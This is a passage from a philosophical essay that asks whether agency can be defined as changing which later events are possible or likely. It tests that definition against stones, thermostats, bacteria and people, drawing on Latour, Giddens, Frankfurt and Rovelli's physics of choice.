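# Can Agency Be Defined as Influence over What Can Happen Next?

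## What does it mean to define agency by its influence on later possibilities?

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is whatever has that capacity. Philosophers, psychologists, anthropologists, biologists and physicists disagree about how much something must be able to do to count as an agent. Some definitions count something as an agent if what it does changes which later courses of events are possible, or how likely they are. These definitions are attractive because they don't require a mind, an intention or a language, so they can cover simple organisms, and perhaps groups and machines, as well as people. But a stone that rolls into a stream can also divert the water to where it could not have run before, and few people would call the stone an agent.

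### The broad and the narrow use of the word

The stone is clearly an agent in an old sense of the word. Markus Schlosser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, uses the Oxford English Dictionary to trace "agent" to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter. The dictionary's most general definition still covers both persons and things. Fire is active in this sense when it burns a log, the opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, add the example of a river eroding the rocks along its banks. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke kept this broad use in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, even while working out what is special about people. He called things with no thought or will "necessary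 agents", which are agents but are never free.

The narrow use of "agency" reserves the word for intentional action. Its modern form comes from Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), and Schlosser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, calls it the standard conception. On this view, whatever else an agent does derives from what the agent does intentionally. Suppose a woman flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. She alerts him unintentionally, but it is still something she does, because the same event is intentional under another description, lighting the room. Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, which Davidson explained causally, as movement caused by a desire for some end together with a belief about how to reach it. Critics find this conception too demanding, because simple organisms seem to do things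 and it is hard to credit them with beliefs and desires. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, adds that anyone who starts from intentional action will struggle to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. Defenders can answer that the standard conception describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds, such as the "minimal agency" that some theorists find in bacteria.

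Philosophers' vocabulary has shifted toward the critics' view, with "agency" becoming more common relative to "action." Anscombe did not use the word "agency" in her main work on action. Schlosser searched the titles in the Philosopher's Index, a database of philosophy publications. He found 678 with "action" and 75 with "agency" for 1960 to 1989, and 1,230 and 597 for 1990 to 2014. He thinks the shift came partly from resistance to the idea that all agency is intentional action.

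### The influence definition and its vocabulary

Under the influence definition, something is an agent if what it does changes which later courses of events are possible or likely. Versions of this idea appear in several fields. In psychology, Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory defines agency as a person's capability to influence the course of events through their own actions, according to *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (2023). Vorhölter (2024), in *Agency*, reports that anthropologists have used the concept to study how people try to influence or change the worlds they live in. The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, describes an acting agent as a place where one history of the world can branch into several. Tsiokos (2026), in the preprint *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, is the most explicit, requiring an agent to have at least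 two feasible policies that lead to measurably different futures outside it. A policy here is the rule that links what a system receives to what it does. These writers have different subjects and may not mean the same thing by agency.

A *state* is the condition of a system at one moment, described in as much detail as the purpose requires. For a door, "open" and "closed" may be enough. A *trajectory* is one course of events through time, or a path through the possible states. If a door is closed now and will be checked at two later moments, it has four possible trajectories: it is closed at both checks, open only at the first, open only at the second, or open at both. Locking the door and taking away the key leaves only the first trajectory. A strong spring that pulls the door shut leaves all four possible but makes the ones with an open door less likely. *Active Inference as a Model of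 Agency* (2024) describes trajectories in a more general form, using a probability density over whole trajectories.

The future is *open* when more than one trajectory is possible given everything up to now. Whether it is open always depends on the level of description. For example, a full description of a door's hinges, the weather and the people in the house might allow only one possible future for the door.

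A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If the caretaker had not locked the door, the visitor would have walked in." David Lewis's theory, the best known of those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), compares possible worlds. The statement is true if some world with an unlocked door and a visitor inside resembles the actual world more than any world with an unlocked door and no visitor inside. The comparison normally holds the past fixed up to about the moment of the change, so we can't argue that an unlocked door would have meant a different caretaker. Lewis later extended his theory to cover chance. Suppose a bomb explodes if a Geiger counter clicks often enough within ten minutes, and someone turns a dial so that fewer clicks are needed. Without the turn, the bomb might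 still have gone off, but the chance would have been much smaller, which is enough for causal dependence in Lewis's theory. The words "or likely" in the influence definition cover such cases.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside to see what changes as a result. A low barometer reading goes with storms because both depend on air pressure, so pushing the needle down by hand, regardless of the pressure, doesn't change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says the change must be "surgical", meaning that any effect on the outcome must run through the variable that the intervention sets. Giving patients a useless drug fails this test if they recover because someone gave them a pill. Any outside process with the right causal structure can be an intervention, even if no human is involved. A definition of agency can therefore use interventions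 without presupposing agents, as it would if it relied on free human interventions.

### Four readings, and a closed door

"Changes what can happen next" has at least four meanings, and the door can separate them.

(a) The thing may make an actual difference. The closed door keeps out the draught, so a candle that would otherwise have gone out stays lit. Every physical thing makes differences like this.

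(b) It may change which later trajectories are possible, or how probable they are, regardless of what then happens. An example from Locke shows how this differs from changing what actually happens. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. The lock has removed every future in which he leaves, but he does what he would have done without it. A closed but unlocked door can change what happens by making one outcome more likely, without removing any possibility. For example, a caller may take the closed door as a sign that nobody wants visitors and go home, though she could have turned the handle.

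(c) The thing may select among trajectories open to it. A man deciding whether to open a door has such alternatives, and a computer that controls the door may have them too, but the door itself has none. Rovelli states the condition formally. Let *Q*₁(*t*), …, *Q*ₙ(*t*) be the possible evolutions of the large-scale world, including the chooser, and let the action last from *t*ₐ to *t*_b. Then *Q*ᵢ(*t*) = *Q*ⱼ(*t*) for every pair before *t*ₐ, and *Q*ᵢ(*t*) ≠ *Q*ⱼ(*t*) for some pair after *t*_b, so the same past can lead to different futures. A timer that opens the door at eight and shuts it at six selects nothing, but its schedule looks like a choice to anyone who models it as one. In a toy simulation by Tsiokos, a schedule imposed from outside registered as control under the wrong model and as no control under the right one.

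(d) It may select because of what the trajectories contain. A woman keeps the door shut because the cat would run out, but opens it if the cat is at a neighbour's. Rovelli's condition does not require this kind of selection. He allows the process inside the chooser to be either a computation about possible futures or random, and a lock that opens or stays shut depending on whether an atom decays would satisfy the two equations just as the woman does.

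The case of the woman with the cat is close to the standard conception of agency, although "because of" leaves open whether the selection must work through beliefs and desires. Cases like hers also give the influence definition most of its plausibility. But the definition requires only changing later possibilities, which the door also does.

### Stone, thermostat, bacterium, person

Any version of the definition has to deal with four cases. One is the stone in the stream, which makes an actual difference and changes what the water can do, but has no options to choose from. Locke had a further doubt about such bodies, because a billiard ball that sets another ball moving only passes on motion it received.

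A thermostat switches on the heating when the temperature drops below a set point. Its action depends on the state of the room and changes the room's future, and some writers on artificial intelligence count it as an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) treats it as agent-like only in a broad and metaphorical sense. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to most people's intuition that a thermostat merely reacts, and attributes that intuition to the thermostat's lack of internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. Intuition is weak evidence in a dispute over how broadly to apply a word, but a definition that overrides it needs a reason.

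A bacterium swims towards food and keeps its own metabolism going. On most accounts of belief, it has no beliefs, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether it acts.

A person can satisfy all four readings, though not at every moment. Locke imagines a man who falls into the water when a bridge breaks under him. He diverts the current much as the stone does, regardless of his wishes. Ferrero notes in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* that a man whose arm jerks in a spasm is still an agent, as a kind of being, but is not the agent of that movement. A definition must therefore specify both which things have the capacity for agency and when they are exercising it.

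### What a definition owes

A good definition of agency gives conditions that are sufficient (whatever meets them is an agent) and necessary (nothing is an agent without them). The stone is a problem for sufficiency. Necessity also has problems, which arise when people let a process continue without intervening. Ferrero mentions sailing with the wind, where the sailor watches and is ready to correct the course. If the wind holds, her readiness doesn't actually change where the boat goes. It does change what was likely to happen, because she would have stepped in if the wind had turned. The example therefore refutes a definition based on actual difference, but not one based on changed probabilities.

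A definition should also draw a useful contrast. Ferrero complains that "make things happen" and "make a difference" also describe the sun causing sunburn and vinegar curdling milk. He wants to distinguish doings from mere happenings, which matters in practice because dodging a dog that gives chase takes different tactics from dodging a ball. He offers no definition himself and recommends any quick formula only as a placeholder while the inquiry continues.

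A counterexample does not settle the matter by itself, because there are two respectable ways to respond. One is to revise the definition, as Lewis did with causation. He began with the idea that an effect depends on its cause, meaning that it would not have happened without the cause. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second holds back on seeing her shoot, but would have fired otherwise. The first assassin's aiming is one of the causes of the death, even though the dictator would have died without it. Lewis therefore kept dependence as sufficient for causation but no longer treated it as necessary, and required a chain of dependences instead. Here, the bullet's flight depends on the aiming, and the death depends on the bullet's flight. The case also matters for the definition of agency as influence. Because the second assassin is ready to fire, the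 first hardly changes whether the dictator dies, though she does change whose bullet kills him. Her influence therefore depends on how finely one describes the trajectories.

The other way is to accept the odd result. Barzegar and colleagues define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings for use in later interactions. They concede that even a single electron could in principle qualify, provided that it could categorise its environment by its position and spin, but they keep the definition. This is legitimate if the definition is useful in other ways, though it weakens the contrast between agents and other things.

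A defender of the influence definition faces the same choice with the stone. She can add a condition that the stone doesn't meet, or she can side with Bruno Latour and other defenders of the broad use and accept that the stone has agency.

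## Why not call everything that makes a difference an agent?

Some theorists deliberately define agents broadly enough to include objects like the stone. They work in sociology, political theory, feminist science studies and analytic philosophy, and they use the broad definition for different purposes.

### What the broad use is for

Latour was a French sociologist who helped found actor-network theory, which studies social life by tracing the links between people and things. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he counts anything that can "modify a state of affairs by making a difference" as an actor. To check, a researcher asks whether the thing changes the course of some other agent's action, and whether any trial would reveal the change. A hammer passes this test because driving in a nail with a hammer is a different activity from trying to do it without one. Kettles, baskets and lists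 pass too. Vorhölter notes in her survey of the anthropology of agency that intention plays almost no part in this approach.

Latour wants to explain how power lasts. Baboons have little besides social skill to hold their relations together, so they have to keep repairing them. Human hierarchies last longer, and Latour thinks this is because people build them into objects that keep working unattended. A shepherd can guard her flock with a dog, or put up barbed wire and go home. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, granted that material things affect the speed and even the direction of social change, but he denied that they supply any of its motive force. Under the influence definition, changing the direction of events is enough for agency. Durkheim therefore accepted the facts that Latour starts from but would not call material things agents.

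Latour's best-known example is the speed bump. One driver slows down near a school to obey the speed limit sign, and another slows down because a bump in the road would damage his suspension. Road designers put both the sign and the bump there, so a sociologist who studied only the sign would miss one of the ways the town controls its traffic.

Latour thinks that things can allow, encourage, block or forbid an action, or make it possible, as well as determine it. He doesn't claim that the bump determines what the driver does. Most of these kinds of influence change which later events are possible or likely, so his actors fit the influence definition almost exactly. He also rejects the idea that people and things are alike. He remarks that small children can tell people from billiard balls and still follow a story in which both play a part.

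Latour's argument from verbs is weaker than his others. We say that kettles boil water and locks close rooms, and he asks whether those verbs don't stand for actions. But grammar is poor evidence about agency, because languages mark agents differently. In Vorhölter's example, "the boy broke the window", Samoan puts a special marker on the word for the boy and English doesn't. English speakers also say that the window broke, and nobody infers that the window did something. The comparison between working with and without a hammer is better evidence, since it would give the same result in any language.

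The political theorist Jane Bennett adopts Latour's word "actant" in her book *Vibrant Matter* and applies it broadly. Sharon Krause's *Agency* (2017) quotes her as including electrons, trees, wind and electromagnetic fields. Bennett argues that what we take for one individual's agency usually belongs to an "assemblage" of many things. For example, a speaker's words reach a listener only because molecules in the air carry the vibration. Krause adds a historical case from the ecologist Aldo Leopold, in which settlers in the American South and Midwest brought cows, ploughs, fire and axes to land covered in cane, and bluegrass replaced it. Leopold asks whether the settlers would have stayed, and whether there would have been a Louisiana Purchase or a Civil War, if the soil had produced a useless weed instead. He concludes that the plants also influenced the course of history. Bennett wants this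 broad use of "actant" to weaken the sharp ranking of human beings above the rest of nature.

Karen Barad, a theorist trained in physics, comes closest to the wording of the influence definition. Barad (2003) describes agency in terms of changing possibilities for acting, in a world whose future is always open. The argument starts from the physicist Niels Bohr's view that an experimental arrangement that gives a particle a definite position rules out a definite momentum. Barad generalises this to all encounters. In an ordinary interaction, two things that already have definite properties meet and affect each other. Barad instead calls encounters "intra-actions", because the things involved get their boundaries and properties only through the encounter. Each intra-action makes some properties definite and excludes others, and Barad thinks these exclusions make strict determinism impossible.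 This generalisation is hard to accept without further argument. Even if a particle can't have both a definite position and a definite momentum, it doesn't follow that a hospital routine or a building regulation leaves more than one future open.

Barad also says that agency is the changing itself, not something that a person or thing *has*. So if being an agent means possessing a certain capacity, Barad would not call either the stone or a person an agent. This makes Barad's view hard to use in support of a definition that distinguishes agents from everything else. Barad instead wants an account of responsibility in which people must answer for the possibilities that their practices shut out.

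The philosophers Maria Alvarez and John Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, describe an agent as something that makes things happen, meaning that it exercises a power to cause an event of some kind. Everyday speech supports them, since people say that beavers build dams and that oxygen rusts iron. Their purpose is philosophical rather than political, since they want to rescue *agent causation*, the idea that agents themselves cause things, and not only the events inside them. Earlier versions of the idea led to a regress. If an action is an event that its agent causes, we can ask whether causing that event was itself an action. If it was, the agent must have caused that too, and then caused the causing of it, without end. Alvarez and Hyman stop the regress by denying that agents cause their actions. When a man raises his arm, he causes the arm's rising. His action is his causing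 of that event, and he doesn't need to cause that action in turn.

On this account, an agent doesn't need a mind. Acid that dissolves zinc exercises a power to make something happen, so the acid is an agent. The man who dropped the zinc into the acid is also an agent, but he can choose whether to use his power and can choose for a reason. Alvarez and Hyman therefore treat intentional agency as one special kind of agency.

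The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that it is never "up to" the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. Alvarez and Hyman answer that this shows only that the acid can't choose to use its power, not that it has none. Taylor also thought of lifeless things as always passive. They reply that the same thing can be active in one respect and passive in another, like a boxer who lands punches and takes them. They admit Taylor's picture looks plausible for "sticks and stones", but much less so for acid, radium or a volcano. The stone in the stream falls between these examples. Gravity and the slope explain most of its journey down the hill, but once it lies in the water, its own weight and hardness hold the current back.

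Their view is broad, but the influence definition is broader. If a cook forgets to take a sauce off the hob and it burns, Alvarez and Hyman say that his forgetting is not an action, because failing to cause something isn't a way of causing it. (They leave open whether *letting* the sauce burn might sometimes amount to burning it.) But his forgetting made a difference, since the sauce would have been fine if he had remembered. A gap in a river bank also makes a difference, because it lets water escape, although nothing in the gap exerts a power. Anyone who defines agency by difference-making has to account for forgettings and gaps as well as stones.

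### Adding the power to do otherwise

The sociologist Anthony Giddens also connects agency with making a difference, but he reserves it for people. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), he holds that a person who can no longer make any difference to events is no longer an agent, and that an agent could have acted differently at any stage of an action. Acting differently includes holding back. A guard who lets a visitor through a gate is an agent of the visitor's entry because she could have stopped him. The open gate also lets him through, but it had no way of stopping him.

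Giddens needs this condition for his larger theory of structuration. In a passage that Vorhölter quotes, Giddens writes that people consciously use their skills to produce society afresh in every encounter. Institutions shape what people do, but they continue only because people keep acting in ways that maintain them. If nobody could act otherwise, it would be hard to see how people change an institution from within.

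The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid set a similar condition for power in general: "Power to produce any effect implies power not to produce it." Alvarez and Hyman quote this sentence and reject it. They think the acid's power to dissolve zinc is real, even though zinc placed in it under suitable conditions will always dissolve. For Reid and Giddens, agency requires a power that can go unused even when the conditions for using it are in place.

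This rules out the stone, but it depends heavily on what "could have" means. The stone, too, could have rolled the other way if the slope had been different. Giddens must mean more than that, and whatever more he means, rather than making a difference, will separate agents from other things.

### The stone argument

A simple example illustrates the case against the influence definition. A stone comes loose on a hillside, rolls into a stream just below a low stretch of bank, and stays there. Before that, the stream kept to its channel in almost any weather. Now the water backs up behind the stone and, after heavy rain, spills into a meadow.

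Let *S* be 1 if the stone is in the stream and 0 if it isn't, and let *F* be the event that the meadow floods this winter. The word "do" marks an intervention on the stone. With invented numbers, the situation might be:

*P*(*F* | do(*S* = 0)) = 0.01

*P*(*F* | do(*S* = 1)) = 0.60

The stone raises the chance of a flood by 59 percentage points, so it changes what is likely (reading (b)) even in a dry winter when the meadow doesn't flood. In a wet winter, when the meadow floods but would have stayed dry without the stone, it also makes an actual difference (reading (a)). The flood changes the starting point for everything that happens downstream afterwards, including where the silt settles and where the cattle graze. Under the definition, this influence is enough for agency, so the stone is an agent.

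The argument relied only on the stone being solid, heavy and in the way. Every physical object affects something around it, and a detailed enough description will show that the object has changed some later trajectory. A grain of sand in the same stream alters the paths of some water molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the broadest sense of agency, in which agents are "virtually everywhere". So the definition applies to every physical thing and doesn't distinguish agents from the rest.

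A defender might answer that the definition covers only what a thing *does*, and that a stone does nothing, because falling merely happens to it. This seems right, but the definition would then need an independent account of doing, which would be the interesting part. If "does" means "does as an agent", the definition is circular, because we need to know what an agent is before we can apply it. If "does" covers any change or activity in which a thing takes part, then falling and blocking count, and the stone is still an agent.

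Latour's definition can exclude more. His actor has to make a difference to some *other agent's* course of action, and someone has to be able to detect it. A stone that moves in an empty valley and leaves no trace wouldn't count. If the stream drives a mill and the wheel stops, the miller will look for the cause, and then the stone counts. Latour accepts that the same object can be an actor at one time and not at another. A brick wall matters to everyone while the builders are working on it, but afterwards it recedes into the background, even though it still holds up the roof. But this limit depends on whether people are nearby and looking, even though the stone is the same in both valleys. The phrase "other agent" also needs a definition. If the water counts as an agent too, then the empty valley is full of agents affecting one another, and only the requirement of a detectable trace excludes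 anything.

The broad use of "agent" does draw useful distinctions relative to a particular outcome. The speed bump makes a difference to how fast cars go, and the colour of the kerb probably doesn't. Chemists use the word this way when they call some substances, but not others, cleaning agents. But an "agent" of an effect, in this sense, is just a cause of it, and we already have the word "cause". The question about the bacterium or the person was whether it is an agent at all, and listing the effects it has some part in doesn't answer that.

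### Size and success

We can't separate agents from everything else by requiring that they change the future a lot. The asteroid that struck the Earth about 66 million years ago, which most scientists blame for the end of the dinosaurs, changed the later history of life more than almost any other single object. A bacterium that swims towards sugar moves a tiny amount of water and eats a few molecules. If we had a good measure of influence and called everything above some threshold an agent, any threshold low enough to include the bacterium would also include the asteroid. Raising the threshold would exclude the bacterium first and then a person having a quiet day at home, while the asteroid would still count as an agent.

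Setting an upper limit as well would exclude the asteroid, but also anyone who starts a war. Measuring the effect against the energy that went into it doesn't help either. A person can light a whole building by pressing a switch, but a pebble that drops onto a slope of loose snow can start an avalanche, and the ratio of effect to energy there is at least as large. Both ratios are large because the wiring and the snow allow small causes to have large effects.

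Large effects aren't sufficient for agency, and success doesn't seem necessary either. A prisoner throws her weight against a cell door that she believes is unlocked, and the bolt holds. She would have been in the cell that evening whether or not she pushed, but she did something, and did it for a reason. The stone changed the outcome downstream but doesn't seem to have done anything in that sense.

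The definition covers some failed attempts. A swimmer who tries to rescue a child but fails because of the current still made a rescue more likely than if she had stayed on the beach, so she meets reading (b). The prisoner's case is harder, because the bolt had ruled out her escape before she pushed. A defender could say that she changed *something*, since she bruised her shoulder and made a noise. That is true, but counting such small changes brings back the fine level of description at which every grain of sand is an agent.

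Krause would not accept this verdict as it stands. She holds that having an effect is as much a part of agency as taking the initiative, and that it depends on how other people respond. Her examples concern racism in the United States, and one comes from her time as a door-to-door fundraiser in a rich white suburb of Boston. One evening a young Black colleague came late to the meeting point, and the manager complained that he could at least have run. He answered that if he ran in that neighbourhood, people would think he had stolen a television. His running would have had an effect he didn't intend and couldn't prevent. Krause calls cases like this failures of agency, and they are a real loss to the person. But the man was still an agent, because he foresaw how people would react and walked instead. People can have a capacity even when circumstances prevent them from using it, and a theory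 needs both facts to describe what went wrong for him. Giddens can say the same about the prisoner, provided that the capability he requires for agency is a general one, not the power to open this particular door.

### The political dispute

The anthropologist Alf Hornborg, the best-known critic of the broad use, argues in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017) against dissolving the distinctions between subject and object, society and nature, and human and non-human. He could accept everything in the stone argument except the word "agent". On this view, the speed bump has consequences that matter, but the agents are the people who ordered it, paid for it and laid it.

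Hornborg has a political reason for insisting on those distinctions. He thinks nobody can expose the power relations behind exploitation and environmental damage without them. The disagreement is clearest over *fetishism*, Karl Marx's term for treating relations between people as if they were properties of things. For example, money in a savings account seems to grow by itself, but other people's work pays the interest. According to *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, posthumanists find the concept condescending, while Marxists find it emancipatory. Both reactions are understandable, because calling a belief in an object's powers fetishism means telling the believer that he is mistaken, which may insult him or be the first step in freeing him.

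Both sides say that they oppose domination. Hornborg (2026, the Spanish translation of a 2021 paper) says that most defenders of "object agency" share an ambition to fight the modern distinctions that they believe drive Euro-American domination and neocolonialism. He wants to keep those distinctions, also in order to fight domination. Andreas Malm, who writes about climate and capitalism, criticizes the defenders' position more strongly in *The Progress of This Storm*, arguing that denying the difference between humanity and nature is useless for climate action and helps to keep things as they are.

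Latour would find the charge strange, because he brought objects into sociology to explain "the crushing exercise of power". He argues that talk of invisible social forces hides how the powerful keep their position, and that looking at the fences and locks reveals it. He also mentions the road designers when he discusses the speed bump. So Hornborg and Latour agree about the drivers, the bump and the town planners. Hornborg worries that readers will adopt the vocabulary and forget the planners. That is a reasonable worry about word choice, but it isn't evidence that Latour's descriptions are false.

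Krause accepts Bennett's claim that human agency depends on many other things, but she refuses to call all of those things agents. Hurricane Katrina caused great misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds the hurricane to account for it. We hold agents to account because they can respond to ideas about what ought to be. Krause thinks that some animals can do this to some degree, so she doesn't limit agency to human beings. She also doubts that calling nature an agent is a good way to raise its moral standing, because that argument relies on the assumption that only agents have moral standing, which put nature below human beings in the first place.

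Barad's version has a different problem. Hanna Meißner, in *Conversing with the Unexpected*, points out that the challenge to human agency comes from humans and is addressed to a human "we", who are supposed to seek responsible relations with others. Barad says that changing possibilities bring a responsibility to intervene, but it makes sense to urge that responsibility only on readers, not on the river. Meißner is sympathetic to Barad and doesn't think this paradox refutes Barad's view. She proposes keeping both ways of thinking about agency without resolving the contradiction between them.

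Defenders of the broad use have two main replies. One is that the critics ask about the wrong unit. If agency always belongs to a network, it is a mistake to ask whether the stone has it apart from the stream. Bennett says that "the productive power behind effects is always a collectivity". This is a good account of how effects come about, but we still have to ask whether the network is an agent. The stone, the slope, the rain and the low bank together flood the meadow. If every such collection is an agent, we have the same problem with larger units. If only some are, we need a way to tell which, and an obvious candidate is whether the collection includes a person who can make decisions.

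The other reply is that "actor" is a term used as part of a research method. In a dialogue with an imaginary student, Latour compares actor-network theory to a pencil or a brush, rather than to the shape someone draws with it. A researcher who begins with a list of possible actors, all of them human, will overlook the fence. If she instead begins by counting anything that makes a difference as an actor, she can sort the actors into kinds later.

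This reply defends Latour against the stone argument, because a rule for starting an inquiry can include too much without harm. It also means that his formula doesn't compete with a definition of agency, so we can't use it to explain what the bacterium has that the stone lacks.

### Causation of the right kind

A natural repair is to require that the difference come from the agent's own mind. This is roughly Davidson's causal account of action, now called the standard theory, with the added condition that the mental states cause the movement in the right way. It excludes the stone, which has no mental states, but still counts the prisoner at the cell door as an agent, because her wish to escape moved her body even though the door didn't open.

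The phrase "in the right way" is there because of an example from Davidson, quoted in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hand loosens, and the other man falls.

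The climber's belief and desire caused the movement, were about that movement and its result, and made an enormous difference to what could happen next. But he didn't let go of the rope as an action; his hand slipped because he was shaken. If he had calmly decided to drop the man, the same belief and desire would have led to the same movement and the same death, and it would have been a killing. The two cases differ in how the mental states caused the hand to move. Philosophers call the sequence of causes in the climber's case a *deviant causal chain*, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right kind of chain is.

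The case is also a serious problem for the influence definition. Even if the definition requires that someone's thoughts make the difference and that the outcome match those thoughts, what happens may still not be an action.

Many defenders of the standard theory think the problem is timing. Buckareff explains that the climber's mental states play a merely "ballistic" role. They set the movement off, as a thrower launches a ball, and have no further control over it. The usual remedy is to require an intention that guides and sustains the movement as it happens. The calm killer meets this condition, since he would shake the rope free if it stuck to his glove. The nervous climber doesn't meet it, because he has no plan under way that would lead him to correct for a stuck rope.

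Guidance also has to come from the agent. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and then produces the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body always does what he intends, but how it moves is up to the neurophysiologist, even if his policy is to follow the man's wishes every time. Buckareff thinks that such a man isn't acting intentionally, and that replacing the neurophysiologist with a device programmed to carry out his plan wouldn't change this. Myles Brand holds that people never exercise agency when their intentions move their bodies by way of a second person's intentions, while John Bishop allows exceptions.

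Harry Frankfurt, in *The Problem of Action* (1978), draws a more radical conclusion from deviant chains. He thinks the difference between actions and mere happenings lies in whether the agent is guiding the movement as it happens, not in what came before it. Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. Like the sailor with a steady wind, a driver coasting downhill is still guiding the car as long as she is ready to intervene.

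Frankfurt's account doesn't depend on beliefs or reasons, and he illustrates this with a spider. When a spider walks across the ground, it moves its legs. Now suppose that a boy has tied strings to the legs and pulls them along the same paths, so that the spider ends up in the same place. The spider isn't walking, but an observer who recorded only how its position changed would find no difference. Frankfurt concludes that the contrast between acting and being moved applies to creatures much simpler than people.

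The stone is on the passive side of this contrast because nothing in it brings it back on course if a root turns it aside on its way down the hill. But Frankfurt saw that correcting for disturbances isn't enough either. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and a mechanism in the body adjusts them as the light changes, but the person doesn't widen them. Frankfurt therefore distinguishes movements that a person guides from movements that a mechanism inside the person guides. His paper doesn't fully explain this distinction, and it is hard to draw for a spider, which may be little more than a collection of such mechanisms.

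## Is it enough that more than one future is open?

On reading (c), an agent selects among several trajectories open to it. A stone lying in a stream has nothing to choose between, so it isn't an agent. Giddens similarly required that an agent could have acted differently, but he didn't explain what makes it true that someone could have. Physicists, logicians and metaphysicians have each tried to explain this, but it is harder than one might expect to do so in a way that excludes stones.

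### A warm stone that chooses

Rovelli's condition for choosing is that the possible histories of the large-scale world coincide until the action begins and differ once it is over. If there are *N* such histories, the choice produces log₂*N* *bits* of information, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. A guest who picks one of eight identical doors produces three bits, because an observer who couldn't have predicted her choice can now see which door is open. This figure depends only on the number of possible histories, unlike *empowerment*, which measures how much information a system's own actions could carry to its later states. He argues that the information comes from a rise in *entropy*, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the large-scale state of a system. Entropy tends to rise according to the second law of thermodynamics, and choosing must raise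 it because choosing is irreversible.

To show that physics allows this, he constructs a very simple chooser. A warm body at temperature *T*₁ sits in surroundings at a lower temperature *T*₂, which consist of *N* separate parts. From time to time the body touches one of the parts at random, too briefly to cool much. Between contacts the parts even out their temperatures, so just before a contact they all have the same energy *E*. Heat tends to flow from warm to cool, so afterwards one part has energy *E* + *q* and the others still have *E*. Any of the parts could have received the heat, so the large-scale history has *N* branches. The branches share a past and differ after the contact, at least until the parts even out again.

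The rise in entropy limits how large *N* can be. If *C* is the body's heat capacity and *f* is the small fraction of its heat that it loses in one contact, then *q* = *fCT*₁ and the entropy rises by

Δ*S* ≈ *q*/*T*₂ − *q*/*T*₁ = *fC*(*T*₁ − *T*₂)/*T*₂.

The information, log₂*N*, must be less than Δ*S*. As an invented example, let *C* be 1,000 (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1) and let *f* be one hundredth. A body at 300 kelvin in surroundings at 200 kelvin then has Δ*S* ≈ 5, which allows fewer than 2⁵ = 32 alternatives. If the body cools to 240 kelvin, Δ*S* falls to 2 and it can no longer choose among even four alternatives, and at 200 kelvin it can't choose at all.

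The warm body in the model could be a stone. Suppose a stone warmed by the sun occasionally knocks against one of eight cold pebbles. If the temperatures are right, it meets every condition for a system that, in Rovelli's words, "chooses and influences the *future*". Which pebble it touches depends on microscopic details of the stone, the pebbles and whatever jostles them, so the stone doesn't choose in any ordinary sense. But the model requires only that the large-scale past leave the outcome open.

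The model does explain why agency concerns *later* events, which the influence definition assumes. When two billiard balls collide without losing energy, the laws of motion work equally well in reverse. If we hold the past fixed, a world without the collision has a different future, and if we hold the future fixed, it has a different past. So when we say that one ball changed the other's future and not its past, we are only describing the collision from our point of view. The flow of heat from a warm body to a cool one does have a direction in time, and Rovelli traces people's power over the future to it. He thinks a world at a uniform temperature would have no agents.

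### Agents as gaps in a description

Rovelli can accept the warm stone, because he thinks that agency depends on how we describe a system. Physical laws link every event to others, and an agent is a system whose own links we leave out of account. For example, compressing a gas heats it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside. A physicist who is interested only in the gas can call both the person and the wind agents, because she isn't asking why either of them did it. He distinguishes five kinds of agent:

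| Kind | Source of its behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External | Causes that we choose to disregard | A meteorite, in a study of the Moon's surface |
| Internal | A complex inner process that we could reconstruct | A computer that controls a door |
| Random | Genuine chance | A quantum process, such as the decay of an atom |
| Independent | An inner process too complex for us to reconstruct | A man who decides whether to open a door |
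| Supernatural | No physical law, not even a probabilistic one | None known |

The independent agent interests him most, and it fits reading (c) best. But the computer and the man differ only in how much of their workings we can reconstruct. A good enough brain scanner would move the man up to the second row without changing anything he does.

Oddly, the account also implies that the better a person's reasons explain her action, the less it resembles the branching in Rovelli's equations. Rovelli grants that values, rules or plans can explain a choice. When they explain it completely, as a chess program's code explains its next move, the large-scale description already fixes the outcome, and the histories don't branch. The woman in the earlier example keeps the door shut because of the cat. An observer who knows where the cat is and how much she cares about it can predict what she will do,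 which leaves one history instead of two. The thermostat ranks low for the same reason, since the temperature and the set point fix its output, while the warm stone ranks high. Readings (c) and (d) can therefore rank the same cases in opposite orders, so (c) is not just a weaker version of (d).

### Adding a model of the surroundings

Barzegar and colleagues think Rovelli's notion is too weak. They take him to count every interacting system as an agent, and they wonder what "agent" then adds to "interaction". This is only partly fair, because he distinguishes that wide sense from independent agency, which must be unpredictable and irreversible and have a detectable effect on the large-scale world. But the warm stone meets these narrower conditions too, so the objection still applies.

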